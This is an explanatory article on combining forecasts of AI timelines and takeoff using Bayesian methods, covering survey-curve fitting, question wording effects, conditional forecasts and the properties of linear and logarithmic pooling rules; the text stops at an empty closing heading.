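# Combining forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff with Bayesian methods

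## The question and the forecasts to be combined

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone, such as the ability to do any office job as well as a person. A takeoff forecast is about how long AI then takes to get from one stated level of capability to a much higher one. Researchers, forecasting websites and small independent groups publish forecasts of both, and their dates differ by decades. Bayesian methods combine these forecasts by treating each one as evidence that a person can use to revise their own belief.

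An official might have to decide, at the end of 2026, whether a programme to retrain office workers must be ready by 2028 or can wait until 2035. For each year, she needs a single probability that AI will do most office work by then. Together, these probabilities form her predictive distribution, which includes all the uncertainty she recognises. When she looks for one, she finds several conflicting distributions for slightly different events.

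### Where the forecasts stand

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), dated 10 November 2026, forecasts when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. This means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. The update also forecasts the arrival of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually every task.

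METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) moved them most. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had spent eleven weeks studying how far AI speeds up the work of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that benchmark scores for those models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the commentator Zvi also thinks that shorter timelines are the right response to the assessment, but he puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

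The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The institute (FRI) runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments). It asked when more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

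AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published AI research. Its 2023 survey was still the most recent large one when *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field for the think tank RAND in early 2026. The survey asked when machines will outperform people at every task, called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and when they will have taken over every occupation, called full automation of labour (FAOL). Metaculus, a website where members of the public post forecasts, asks about a "general AI system" that must meet four conditions, one of which involves robotics. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports where that forecast stood in February 2026.

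| Forecast | Made in | Event | 25% by | 50% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | – | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | TED-AI | – | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, from 80,000 Hours | Feb 2026 | General AI system | 2029 | 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Apr–May 2026 | Panel majority agrees AGI exists, if it does so before 2100 | 2039 | 2050 |
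| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | The same | – | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, from Sarma and colleagues and 80,000 Hours | 2023 | HLMI | early 2030s | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, from Sarma and colleagues | 2023 | FAOL | – | 2116 |

Some of this conflict is only apparent, because the forecasts concern different milestones. The AI Impacts survey's medians for HLMI and FAOL were 69 years apart, so the choice of milestone alone can move a date by more than the gap between the AI Futures Project and the FRI panel. The effect is smaller on Metaculus, where forecasters expected a "weakly general" system in September 2027 and a general one in November 2030, according to a listing of uncertain date. The forecasts also differ in age. The FRI panel answered six months before METR's assessment appeared, and the AI Impacts respondents three years before.

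Correcting for all that would not make the forecasts agree. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still come to very different conclusions. Each forecaster is also uncertain. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the FRI panel, splits the total variation in the experts' forecasts into uncertainty within each expert and disagreement between experts, and finds that each makes up about half. An official who measured her uncertainty only by the spread of the experts' best guesses would therefore leave out about half of it.

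### Four kinds of input

Survey organisers put the same questions to many people, usually chosen for their knowledge. AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had recently published AI papers, and thousands answered. FRI surveys the same panel every month, so it can see who has changed their mind. Respondents know the technology, but most have no practice in forecasting. The wording of a question can also shift the median answer by ten to fifteen years.

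On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability distribution and revise it later, and the site continually combines them. In prediction markets, participants trade contracts that pay out if the event happens, and the price serves as the probability. Both need resolution criteria precise enough to settle disputes. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money market that copies the Metaculus question, includes one such criterion, a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which judges try to tell the machine from a person. 80,000 Hours finds the full definition too strict, since it requires robotics, and also too loose, since a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. Participants are self-selected, and on this question they seem to have an unusual interest in AI.

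An individual judgement is the date a person gives after weighing everything they know. These judgements are hard to collect. FutureSearch, which tracks how such forecasts change over time, notes that most famous people in AI make no specific predictions, and that those who do seldom update them. It compares the remaining forecasters using one rough definition of AGI, but acknowledges that the definition fits some of their forecasts poorly. Forecasts by the heads of AI companies are also individual judgements. These people see the next generation of systems before anyone else does, but they also need to raise money, which may bias their forecasts.

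An explicit model is a set of equations that turns assumptions about computing power, research staff and the usefulness of AI in research into dates. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers both timelines and takeoff, giving one date for the Automated Coder (full automation of coding) and another for superintelligence. Because the right input values are unknown, the modellers assign each input a probability distribution, draw values at random, run the equations, and repeat. The spread of the resulting dates is the forecast, which still depends on the modellers' judgement about the inputs. When the group replaced its earlier model with this one, the date for full coding automation became three to five years later, in large part because its members now assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The group also doesn't simply adopt the model's results, and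 the November update lists them separately from several simple extrapolations and from the authors' "all-things-considered" forecasts.

### Distributions, odds and Bayes' rule

Write *T* for the date on which AI reaches a milestone. The cumulative distribution function, or CDF, is

F(t) = P(T ≤ t),

the probability that AI has reached the milestone by year *t*. The median is the date at which F equals one half. A reading from early 2025 of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had F at 25% in October 2026, 50% in April 2030 and 75% in April 2038, with 1.7% left over for dates after 2199. The step from 50% to 75% took more than twice as long as the step from 25% to 50%. Most timeline forecasts lean this way, with a long tail of late dates, and a single year describes them badly.

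The CDF also accounts for the probability of the condition, which a conditional median leaves out. FRI's experts gave a median of 2050 on the condition that the panel agrees before 2100, and they put 80% on that condition. Their unconditional probability that the panel agrees by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so their unconditional median is later than 2050.

The duration of takeoff is T₂ − T₁, where T₁ is the date AI reaches the lower capability level and T₂ is the date it reaches the higher one. A shorter duration means a faster takeoff. In early 2025, the Metaculus page for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* also showed a forecast of 42.2 months from weak AGI to the first superintelligence.

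For a yes-or-no event with probability *p*, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4 and log odds of −1.39, 50% means even odds and log odds of zero, and 80% means odds of 4 to 1 and log odds of +1.39. Log odds stretch the scale near certainty. Going from 50% to 60% raises the log odds by 0.41, while going from 95% to 99% raises them by 1.65. This matches the intuition that it takes a lot of evidence to become nearly sure.

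Bayes' rule states how a probability should change when evidence comes in. For a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where the bar means "given". Suppose that before METR's assessment the official gave 20% to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. Suppose she also thinks that a doubled pace of progress at Anthropic had a 60% chance of showing up by now if such a system is that close, and a 10% chance if it is not. (These numbers are invented.) The two ways of arriving at the evidence have probabilities 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so her new probability is 0.12/0.20, or 60%. In odds the sum is shorter. She starts at 1 to 4, multiplies by the likelihood ratio 0.6/0.1 = 6, and ends at 6 to 4. In log odds she adds 1.79 to −1.39.

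Lifland and colleagues did much the same by computer. They took their existing model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, the figure they derive from METR's assessment. Among those histories, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later. The procedure is sound, but the result depends on histories that were improbable under the model. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version had assigned a probability of less than 4% to a speed-up that large by November.

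### Independence, correlation and exchangeability

Suppose next that a colleague tells the official that he, too, has become much more confident about 2027. If she treats this as new evidence of the same strength, she multiplies her odds by six again, to 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. But if he became more confident only because he read METR's assessment, she has counted that assessment twice.

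Two events are independent when learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other, as with the rolls of two dice. Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Umbrella sales rise with rainfall, so their correlation is positive. AI forecasts are correlated in several ways. For example, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. This correlation wasn't inevitable, since someone could expect high scores but think they mean little for when HLMI will arrive.

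The correlation between forecasters' errors, though, is what matters for combining forecasts. Two thermometers in a garden usually agree because they measure the same air, so their agreement is not a sign of a fault. But if both hang in full sun on a 20-degree day, they may both read 26, and anyone who trusts them because they match will be six degrees off. If one hangs in the sun and the other over a cold drain, they may read 23 and 17, which average to the correct temperature. We can see whether forecasts agree as soon as we have them, but finding a shared error requires more information, such as the true temperature or where the thermometers hang.

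Forecasters can disagree with one another and still all err in the same direction. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters, the public and AI experts all expected slower progress over the last 18 months than occurred.

Forecasters' opinions can converge without any new measurement. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project estimated from self-reports that the boost AI gives to researchers' productivity was doubling every 3.6 months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the update, settled on five months, partly out of deference to two researchers he respects who sensed a slower pace. Deferring to them may well have improved his forecast, but it also made his forecast less useful as a check on theirs.

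Exchangeability is a weaker judgement than independence. Suppose the official takes ten thermometers of the same make out of one box. She has no reason to expect a different reading from the third than from the seventh, and swapping their labels would not change her beliefs, so they are exchangeable for her. They need not be independent, because the factory may have set the whole batch two degrees too high, and a fault in the first would make her suspect the rest. If she then learns that the third has been lying on a radiator, they are no longer exchangeable either. She might treat a hundred anonymous survey respondents as exchangeable. She could hardly do the same with the head of an AI company, a superforecaster who answered in 2022 and a simulation model, because she already knows things about each that bear on how it might be wrong.

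### Whose belief a combined forecast is

No fact about the forecasts alone settles how to combine them. The result is somebody's belief after hearing the others. If f₁ to fₙ are the forecasts the official has collected, Bayes' rule gives her

P(T | f₁, …, fₙ) ∝ P(T) × P(f₁, …, fₙ | T),

where ∝ means "in proportion to". The first factor on the right is what she believed about the date beforehand. The last is her view of the forecasters: how likely they were to say these things, jointly, if the milestone really arrives at T. No forecaster can supply that factor for her, and it is where independence, correlation and exchangeability enter.

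Two officials with identical folders of forecasts can therefore reach different distributions without either making a mistake. The November update has six authors. One official may treat them as six independent forecasters who agree on 2027. Another may see one research group with a shared model, moved mainly by a single assessment with much of its evidence redacted, and count them as little more than one forecaster. A plain average of all the forecasts would not avoid these assumptions, because equal weights already reflect a judgment about whose forecasts should count and how many times. Sarma and colleagues add that people who accept the same forecast may still act differently because their values, options and constraints differ, but that is a separate matter that arises once each official has a distribution to act on.

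## Putting survey answers and model outputs into the same form

The official cannot yet compare her forecasts directly. A survey gives her a few numbers from each of thousands of people, a model gives her many simulated dates, and FRI's panel gives her a conditional median. She needs a CDF from each source, for the same event and under the same conditions. Producing these CDFs requires a series of choices that have little to do with AI, and a few of them move the dates by decades.

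### Fitting a curve to three answers

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed AI Impacts' 2023 survey from the raw answers. Half of the respondents were asked in how many years a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half were asked for the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, or 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL. Each person's answers give three points on a CDF, but the years or probabilities differ between people, so the analyst has to fit a full curve to each person's points before averaging. *2022 AI expert survey results*, a post about the previous round, calls these curves "attempted reconstructions", which is about right because respondents gave only numbers and never saw the curves.

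AI Impacts used gamma curves. Their density is

g(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k),

where *t* is the number of years from the survey, *k* sets the shape, θ stretches the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability one. The analyst can choose two numbers and has three points to hit. Because θ does nothing but stretch, the ratio of the 50% year to the 25% year depends on *k* alone. Two points settle both *k* and θ, and the curve then passes through the third only by luck.

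A gamma curve that fits two points of a real forecast can miss the third by several years. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My AI Opinions* puts the chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Counted from the start of 2026 to the end of each year, these points are 2, 9 and 20 years away. A gamma curve with *k* of about 0.5 and θ of about 40 years passes through the first two points, but it gives only 69% at 20 years and doesn't reach 75% until 26 years, in early 2052.

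Since the curve must miss somewhere, the analyst has to decide which misses are worst. AI Impacts minimised the squared error, the sum of (p − p̂)², where *p* is the respondent's probability and p̂ the curve's. Adamczewski prefers the log loss,

−Σ [p ln p̂ + (1 − p) ln(1 − p̂)],

which punishes errors near 0 and 1 much harder. One respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, and the squared-error curve made it 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. Compare a curve that stands at 60% where the respondent said 50%. The squared errors of the two curves are nearly the same, about 0.01. Measured above the lowest value it could have taken, the log loss is some 26 times larger for the first. With squared error, the worst fits matched two of a respondent's points and ignored the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. Adamczewski reckons that more than 15% of the fits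 were extremely poor.

But the aggregate changed little when he used a different loss function, or when he replaced the gamma with other standard families or with his own interpolated curves, which pass through all three points exactly. (He has published these curves, but the method behind them is proprietary.) He says he does not fully understand why the effect is so small. Part of the reason is that a 777-fold error in the odds is, in this case, an error of ten percentage points in the probability. If 15% of respondents had errors of that size, all in the same direction, the average would shift by 1.5 points. The errors still matter to someone who wants to use a single person's forecast or who cares about the far tail.

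### How the wording moves the dates

The way AI Impacts put the question mattered far more. These are the median answers to the 2023 survey, as Adamczewski lists them:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
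| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked to name a year gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2043, 20 years out. Those asked to name a probability gave it only 30% by 2043 and 50% by 2063, 40 years out. The well-known 2047 estimate comes from averaging curves from both groups, so it depends on how AI Impacts divided its sample between the two wordings. The same effect appears throughout the survey. For the job of retail salesperson, the median answer to the fixed-year question was a 50% chance by 2043, but about 85% of respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% named an earlier year.

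Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the answers even more. Both milestones require that machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a world with HLMI should also have FAOL, or very nearly, and the FAOL date should be no later. In the survey it was 69 years later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 round, reports a similar gap, with 45 years for HLMI and 122 for FAOL. The question sets also differ slightly in ways besides their definitions. Only the HLMI questions tell respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the FAOL question follows a series about particular occupations. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a 69-year gap.

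Adamczewski treated HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question. He pooled the answers to both with equal weight and took the median of the individual curves instead of their mean.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| Both together, Adamczewski | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

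(Adamczewski's summary table gives 2110 for the FAOL median, though his text gives the published 2116.) In the last column, the combined curve reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either of the curves it combines. Mixing two sets of answers cannot do that if the averaging rule stays the same, so the early date must come largely from the switch from mean to median. The median gives earlier dates at the late end of the curve because it ignores how far out the latest answers are. Adamczewski has very low confidence that this switch is an improvement, and anyone who quotes 2103 should know that the date depends on it.

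He is more confident that a summary should show how much the respondents disagree. The middle half of them gave full automation a 1% to 60% chance by 2048, and a 25% to 100% chance by 2103. Earlier plots showed a narrow band around the average curve, which a casual reader could mistake for that range. The band was a bootstrap interval, which measures how much the average would change if AI Impacts had surveyed different people. It is narrow because the survey collected thousands of answers, and it doesn't measure how uncertain the date is.

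### The survey published in 2026

AI Impacts has since released another round of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median is now 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL. HLMI is five years earlier than in the previous round and FAOL is 18 years earlier. No one has explained why the gap between them has shrunk to 56 years.

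AI Impacts collected the answers behind the new figures in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so they are about sixteen months older than the answers in FRI's panel survey, which was published first. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. It invited authors who had published at six academic venues, where the leading AI companies publish less and less, so their staff are probably underrepresented. The official should replace 2047 and 2116 with 2042 and 2098, and date the new figures to 2024. She can't update Adamczewski's 2073 in the same way, because calculating the median of the combined answers requires the curves, not just the two medians.

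### Conditions, and the chance of "never"

To turn FRI's conditional median of 2050 into an unconditional one, the official needs the 80% chance that the experts gave to the condition. Let G(t) be the conditional CDF, the probability that the panel agrees by year *t* that AGI exists, given that it does so before 2100. For any year up to 2100, the unconditional CDF is

F(t) = 0.8 × G(t).

The unconditional median is the year when F reaches 0.5. To find it, the official has to look for the year when the conditional curve G reaches 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which is some years after 2050.

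The headline figures don't determine how far past 2050 the unconditional median falls, but they do limit it. G is 25% in 2039, 50% in 2050 and, by definition, 100% in 2100. If the experts' probability per year declines from 2039 on, as it does in most timeline forecasts, G can't rise faster after 2050 than its average pace between 2039 and 2050, which would take it to 62.5% in mid-2055. It also can't fall below a straight line from 2050 to 2100, which reaches 62.5% in mid-2062. The unconditional median, where G reaches 62.5%, therefore lies between those dates, six to twelve years after the figure that most people will quote. These numbers give no 90% year, because the unconditional probability is only 80% by 2100. The remaining 20% covers both "after 2100" and "never", and the official must divide it herself if her decision depends on what happens beyond that date.

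A survey that fixes the probabilities and asks for years gives respondents no way to answer "never". Those who doubt that HLMI will ever come still have to give a number of years, and some evidently gave enormous ones, since the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years. The gamma curve then rises to 100% regardless of what the respondent believed. At least a quarter of the respondents' curves reach 100% by 2103. Grilo (2025), in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, interprets this as overconfidence, arguing that people would be unlikely to write 100% when they mean something like 90%. If such an answer is taken literally, no evidence could change that respondent's forecast, because Bayes' rule leaves a probability of exactly one unchanged.

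Simulation models have the same problem when some runs end before AI reaches the milestone. A model's CDF at year *t* is the share of all runs in which AI has reached the milestone by then. Suppose that out of 10,000 runs, 4,250 reach it by 2032 and 1,500 still have not reached it when the simulation stops. The probability for 2032 is 42.5%. If the modeller drops the 1,500 unfinished runs, the probability becomes 4,250/8,500, or 50%, and the forecast is now conditional on AI reaching the milestone before the simulation ends, without being labelled as such.

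Some forecasts are conditional on an event other than the one being forecast. The AI Futures Project's median of 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher assumes that nobody deliberately slows development down by much. In FRI's case, one multiplication is enough because the excluded branch contributes nothing before 2100. Here AI might still reach the milestone despite a slowdown, so the official also has to estimate the probability of a slowdown and the probability of reaching the milestone if one happens. Suppose she gives a slowdown a 20% chance, and a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 a 50% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. Her unconditional probability is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%.

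An old forecast needs a similar correction. The Metaculus forecast of early 2025 gave 25% by October 2026, 50% by April 2030 and 75% by April 2038. If October 2026 has passed and no system has met the conditions, the official has to spread the first 25% over the remaining dates. The new median is the date by which the old forecast gave 0.25 + 0.75/2, which is again 62.5%. By the same reasoning as for FRI, that date falls between January 2032 and April 2034. Anyone who copies April 2030 from the old forecast is therefore using a date that the forecasters would have moved later, even if they had learned nothing else.

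All of this treats a panel as one person with one curve, but a panel's medians need not fit together the way one person's probabilities do. Suppose one expert gives a 95% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if that happens, a 20% chance that it comes by 2050. A second expert says 80% and 50%, and a third says 40% and 90%. The medians of the two answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own unconditional probabilities for 2050 are 19%, 40% and 36%, with a median of 36%. FRI can multiply each person's answers before taking the median, but a reader with only the published medians can't, so for that reader the 62.5% rule is an approximation. Answers to separate questions can be even less consistent. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi complains that the 2023 answers about what AI will be able to do by 2043 are nowhere near consistent, given which of the events imply which others.

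### Events that do not match

Two forecasts that use the same label may not be about the same thing. The meaning of "HLMI", for example, has changed several times. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes an early survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, with a median of 2040, in which HLMI only had to match a typical human. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the researchers who ran a 2019 follow-up to the 2016 survey changed the definition again. More recently, Epoch AI described a group of forecasters who expected HLMI by about 2030 and took the term to cover every task, apparently including robotics. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes what seems to be the same group, with the same median, but defines HLMI as covering every *cognitive* task, which leaves out physical work such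 as plumbing.

Even careful readers sometimes overlook the wording of a survey question. Sarma and colleagues say the FAOL dates are late because full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, but respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

Sometimes survey answers and model outputs don't match because they measure different quantities. In one of its early surveys, FRI asked its panelists what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030. Its report at first gave the result for the "rapid" scenario as the probability of that scenario. FRI then corrected the wording, as a comment under *Introducing LEAP* records, to say that the average expert expects 23% *of panelists* to choose the rapid scenario. An expert could expect this and still be almost certain that most of the panel will choose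 a slower one. FRI's AGI question also depends on the panel's opinion, and a majority might not agree that a system qualifies until well after the first one that does.

### Whether to pool different definitions

Adamczewski's reason for merging HLMI and FAOL is partly practical. People will end up quoting one number whatever the analyst does, and publishing two lets them choose the one they like. He looked at twenty articles that cite the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for full automation, six of them for HLMI alone, one for both, and none for FAOL alone. He also points out that the survey team had always merged the fixed-year and fixed-probability answers, even though these also differ by decades. Anyone who objects to merging on principle would therefore have to publish four curves, one for each combination of question and answer format.

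One objection is that the respondents have no stable opinion for an average to recover. If a change of wording moves the answer from 2047 to 2116, then 2073 depends on the mixing proportions, and a third wording might have given a different result. An average looks even odder for the FAOL answers, because for 2080 and 2100 Adamczewski found one large cluster of probabilities near zero and another near one, so a figure in the middle describes few respondents. He concedes a version of the objection in a footnote and has only moderate confidence in the merger.

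Averaging forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) seems reasonable, for a reason that doesn't extend to most other pairs. It is hard to describe a world in which machines can do every task but not every occupation, so the gap between the two dates is an error in how people answer. Nobody knows which wording brings out the better answer, so averaging is fair as long as anyone using the result keeps the gap as part of their uncertainty. By contrast, AI that dominates experts at cognitive work could exist for years before robots can lay bricks, so averaging forecasts for those two events would not give the probability of any event.

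For events like these, a logical bound is better than an average. If machines can do every task, they can do office work, so the probability that AI can do office work by a given year must be at least as high as the probability of HLMI by then. The latest AI Impacts median therefore gives the official a floor of 50% for 2042 if she trusts the HLMI wording, but only for 2098 if she trusts the FAOL wording. An earlier forecast for office work is consistent with both floors.

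She still wouldn't know when AI will actually do the work. Astral Codex Ten forecasts this separately, giving a 25% chance that fewer than 3 years pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI doing half of them, and a 50% chance that fewer than 10 do. A ten-year gap could matter more to a retraining programme than the choice of curve.

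## Rules for averaging probability distributions

The official now has several CDFs for the same event under the same conditions, and they still differ. The simplest way to combine them is to average them. But she can average probabilities, odds, densities or dates, and the choice changes the resulting curve, sometimes by a lot.

### Four ways to average

Let F₁, …, Fₙ be the forecasters' CDFs and f₁, …, fₙ their densities, and let w₁, …, wₙ be weights that add up to one. (With equal weights, each is 1/n.) The linear pool is the weighted mean of the probabilities,

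F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t).

The logarithmic pool multiplies the densities,

f(t) = c × f₁(t)^w₁ × … × fₙ(t)^wₙ,

where the constant *c* makes the total probability one. For a single yes-or-no event this comes to the geometric mean of the odds, which is the same as averaging the log odds.

To use the median, she takes the middle one of the forecasters' probabilities for each year. Quantile averaging starts from the other axis of the graph. She picks a probability *p*, looks up the year in which each curve reaches it, written Fᵢ⁻¹(p), and averages the years:

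F⁻¹(p) = w₁F₁⁻¹(p) + … + wₙFₙ⁻¹(p).

Suppose one forecaster expects AI to do most office work in 2030 and another expects it in 2040, and each forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. The linear pool has two peaks and a standard deviation of 5.8 years. The logarithmic pool and the quantile average both give a single bell curve centred on 2035, with a standard deviation of three years. Under either of these, the probability of a date between 2032 and 2038 is 68%, compared with only 25% under each original forecast. The reason the forecasters disagree determines whether it makes sense to be that confident in a date neither of them favours.

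Quantile averaging is sensitive to long tails. In the 2023 survey, the original 80% dates for HLMI and FAOL were 2110 and 2843. Their average is 2476, which is determined almost entirely by the FAOL tail. Averaging the logarithms of the waiting times instead gives about 2290, so the result also depends on the scale. Adamczewski found that the largest individual answers in the survey push the mean year for any probability out to practically never. The median was the only method of combining years that he could get to work. It gives the same curve whether one takes the middle year or the middle probability, and he says he chose it for his summary only for that convenience.

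### Small probabilities, and answers of 0% or 100%

Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%. Their odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, and the geometric mean of those odds is about 1 to 30, or a probability of 3.2%. If the first forecaster gives 0.1% instead of 1%, the arithmetic mean falls only to 5.05%, because the 10% forecast contributes five percentage points either way. The geometric mean of odds falls by about two thirds, to a probability of 1.0%.

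In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden defend the sensitivity of pooled odds to extreme probabilities when forecasters are calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A calibrated forecaster needs very strong evidence to give a probability of 0.1%, whereas one who gives 50% may have no evidence at all. Taking the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 3%, while averaging their probabilities gives 25%. The argument fails if the 0.1% comes from overconfidence.

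If one person answers exactly 0%, their odds are zero, so the product of the odds is also zero, however many other people gave a positive probability. If somebody else answers 100%, the product is zero times infinity, which is undefined. Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012), in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, call this a deadlock.

A geometric pool gives zero probability to any outcome that one person gives zero, and this can be right. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg describe two people who start with the same probabilities for two tosses of a coin. One sees that the first toss is heads, the other sees that the second is tails, and each gives zero to the sequences they have ruled out. The geometric pool leaves only heads followed by tails, which is what happened. In their example, the arithmetic mean still gives two thirds of the probability to sequences that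 one of the observers knows to be false.

Survey respondents who give an AI milestone a 0% chance seldom mean that it is impossible. At least half of those asked for the chance of FAOL within ten years answered zero. The curves fitted to the responses add to the problem, because for nearly every year many of them are indistinguishable from 0 or 1. Adamczewski therefore could not apply the geometric mean of odds to the survey data as they stood.

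The usual fix is to set a floor and a ceiling, and Allard and colleagues suggest 0.1% and 99.9%. But the floor may then determine the pooled probability. If half of the respondents say 0% and half say 30%, a floor of 0.1% gives 2%, a floor of 1% gives 6%, and a floor of 10% gives 18%. The arithmetic mean is 15% and needs no floor. Adamczewski tried several limits on the real survey answers and found that the arithmetic mean roughly matches the geometric mean of odds with limits of about 10% and 90%. He considers these limits extreme because the survey itself asked about 10% and 90%.

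### Updating before or after pooling

Suppose two forecasters gave 10% and 50% to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 before METR's assessment, and both accept the official's likelihood ratio of 6. If they update first, they arrive at 40% and 86%, and the geometric mean of their odds is 2 to 1, or 67%. If the official pools first, she gets odds of 1 to 3, then multiplies by 6 and also arrives at 2 to 1. The result doesn't depend on the order, a property called external Bayesianity. Genest (1984) proves in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only rule with this property. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) treat the general case in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*.

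The linear pool fails the test because updating first and then averaging gives 63%, while averaging first gives 30%, which the evidence raises to 72%. The gap comes from keeping the weights equal. With the official's earlier numbers, the forecaster at 50% had implicitly given METR's finding a 35% chance, and the forecaster at 10% had given it only 15%. Someone who had trusted them equally should therefore now give the first a weight of 70% and the second 30%. With those weights, the average of 86% and 40% is 72%, the same as averaging first.

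What the linear pool does have is consistency under marginalisation, which means that she can add outcomes together before pooling or after it and get the same answer. If she averages the forecasters' probabilities for 2028 and for 2029 and adds them, the sum is the average of their probabilities for the two years together. Allard and colleagues report that linear pooling is the only rule with this property. (Strictly, one can also include a fixed prior as an extra forecaster.)

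When experts' odds are pooled, the resulting probabilities may not sum to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which exactly one of three events must happen. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives 32.5% for every event, so the probabilities sum to 97.5%. The medians are each 25% and sum to only 75%. A logarithmic pool over all three events at once correctly gives each a third, but then an event's probability depends on whether it is pooled alone or together with the alternatives.

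In another paper, Genest shows that the only ordinary rule with both properties is one that copies a single forecaster and ignores the others, and calls this result generally unacceptable. The 70-to-30 calculation suggests why no other rule works. Marginalisation requires a linear pool, which handles new evidence correctly only if the weights shift towards whoever expected it. A fixed formula can't make that shift, which is unnecessary only when one forecaster already has all the weight.

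She has to give up one of the two, and external Bayesianity is less useful to her than it first appears. It covers only evidence whose strength everyone agrees on, and AI forecasters seldom agree about that. It also doesn't ensure that pooling makes full use of private evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people who share a prior and toss the same coin separately, one getting 70 heads in 100 and the other 30. If they pool their distributions for the coin's bias geometrically, the result is what one person would believe after 50 heads in 100 tosses. That distribution is centred in the right place but is too wide, because they have 200 tosses between them. The linear pool has peaks near 30% and 70%, values that their combined data make very unlikely.

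### A trap for timelines

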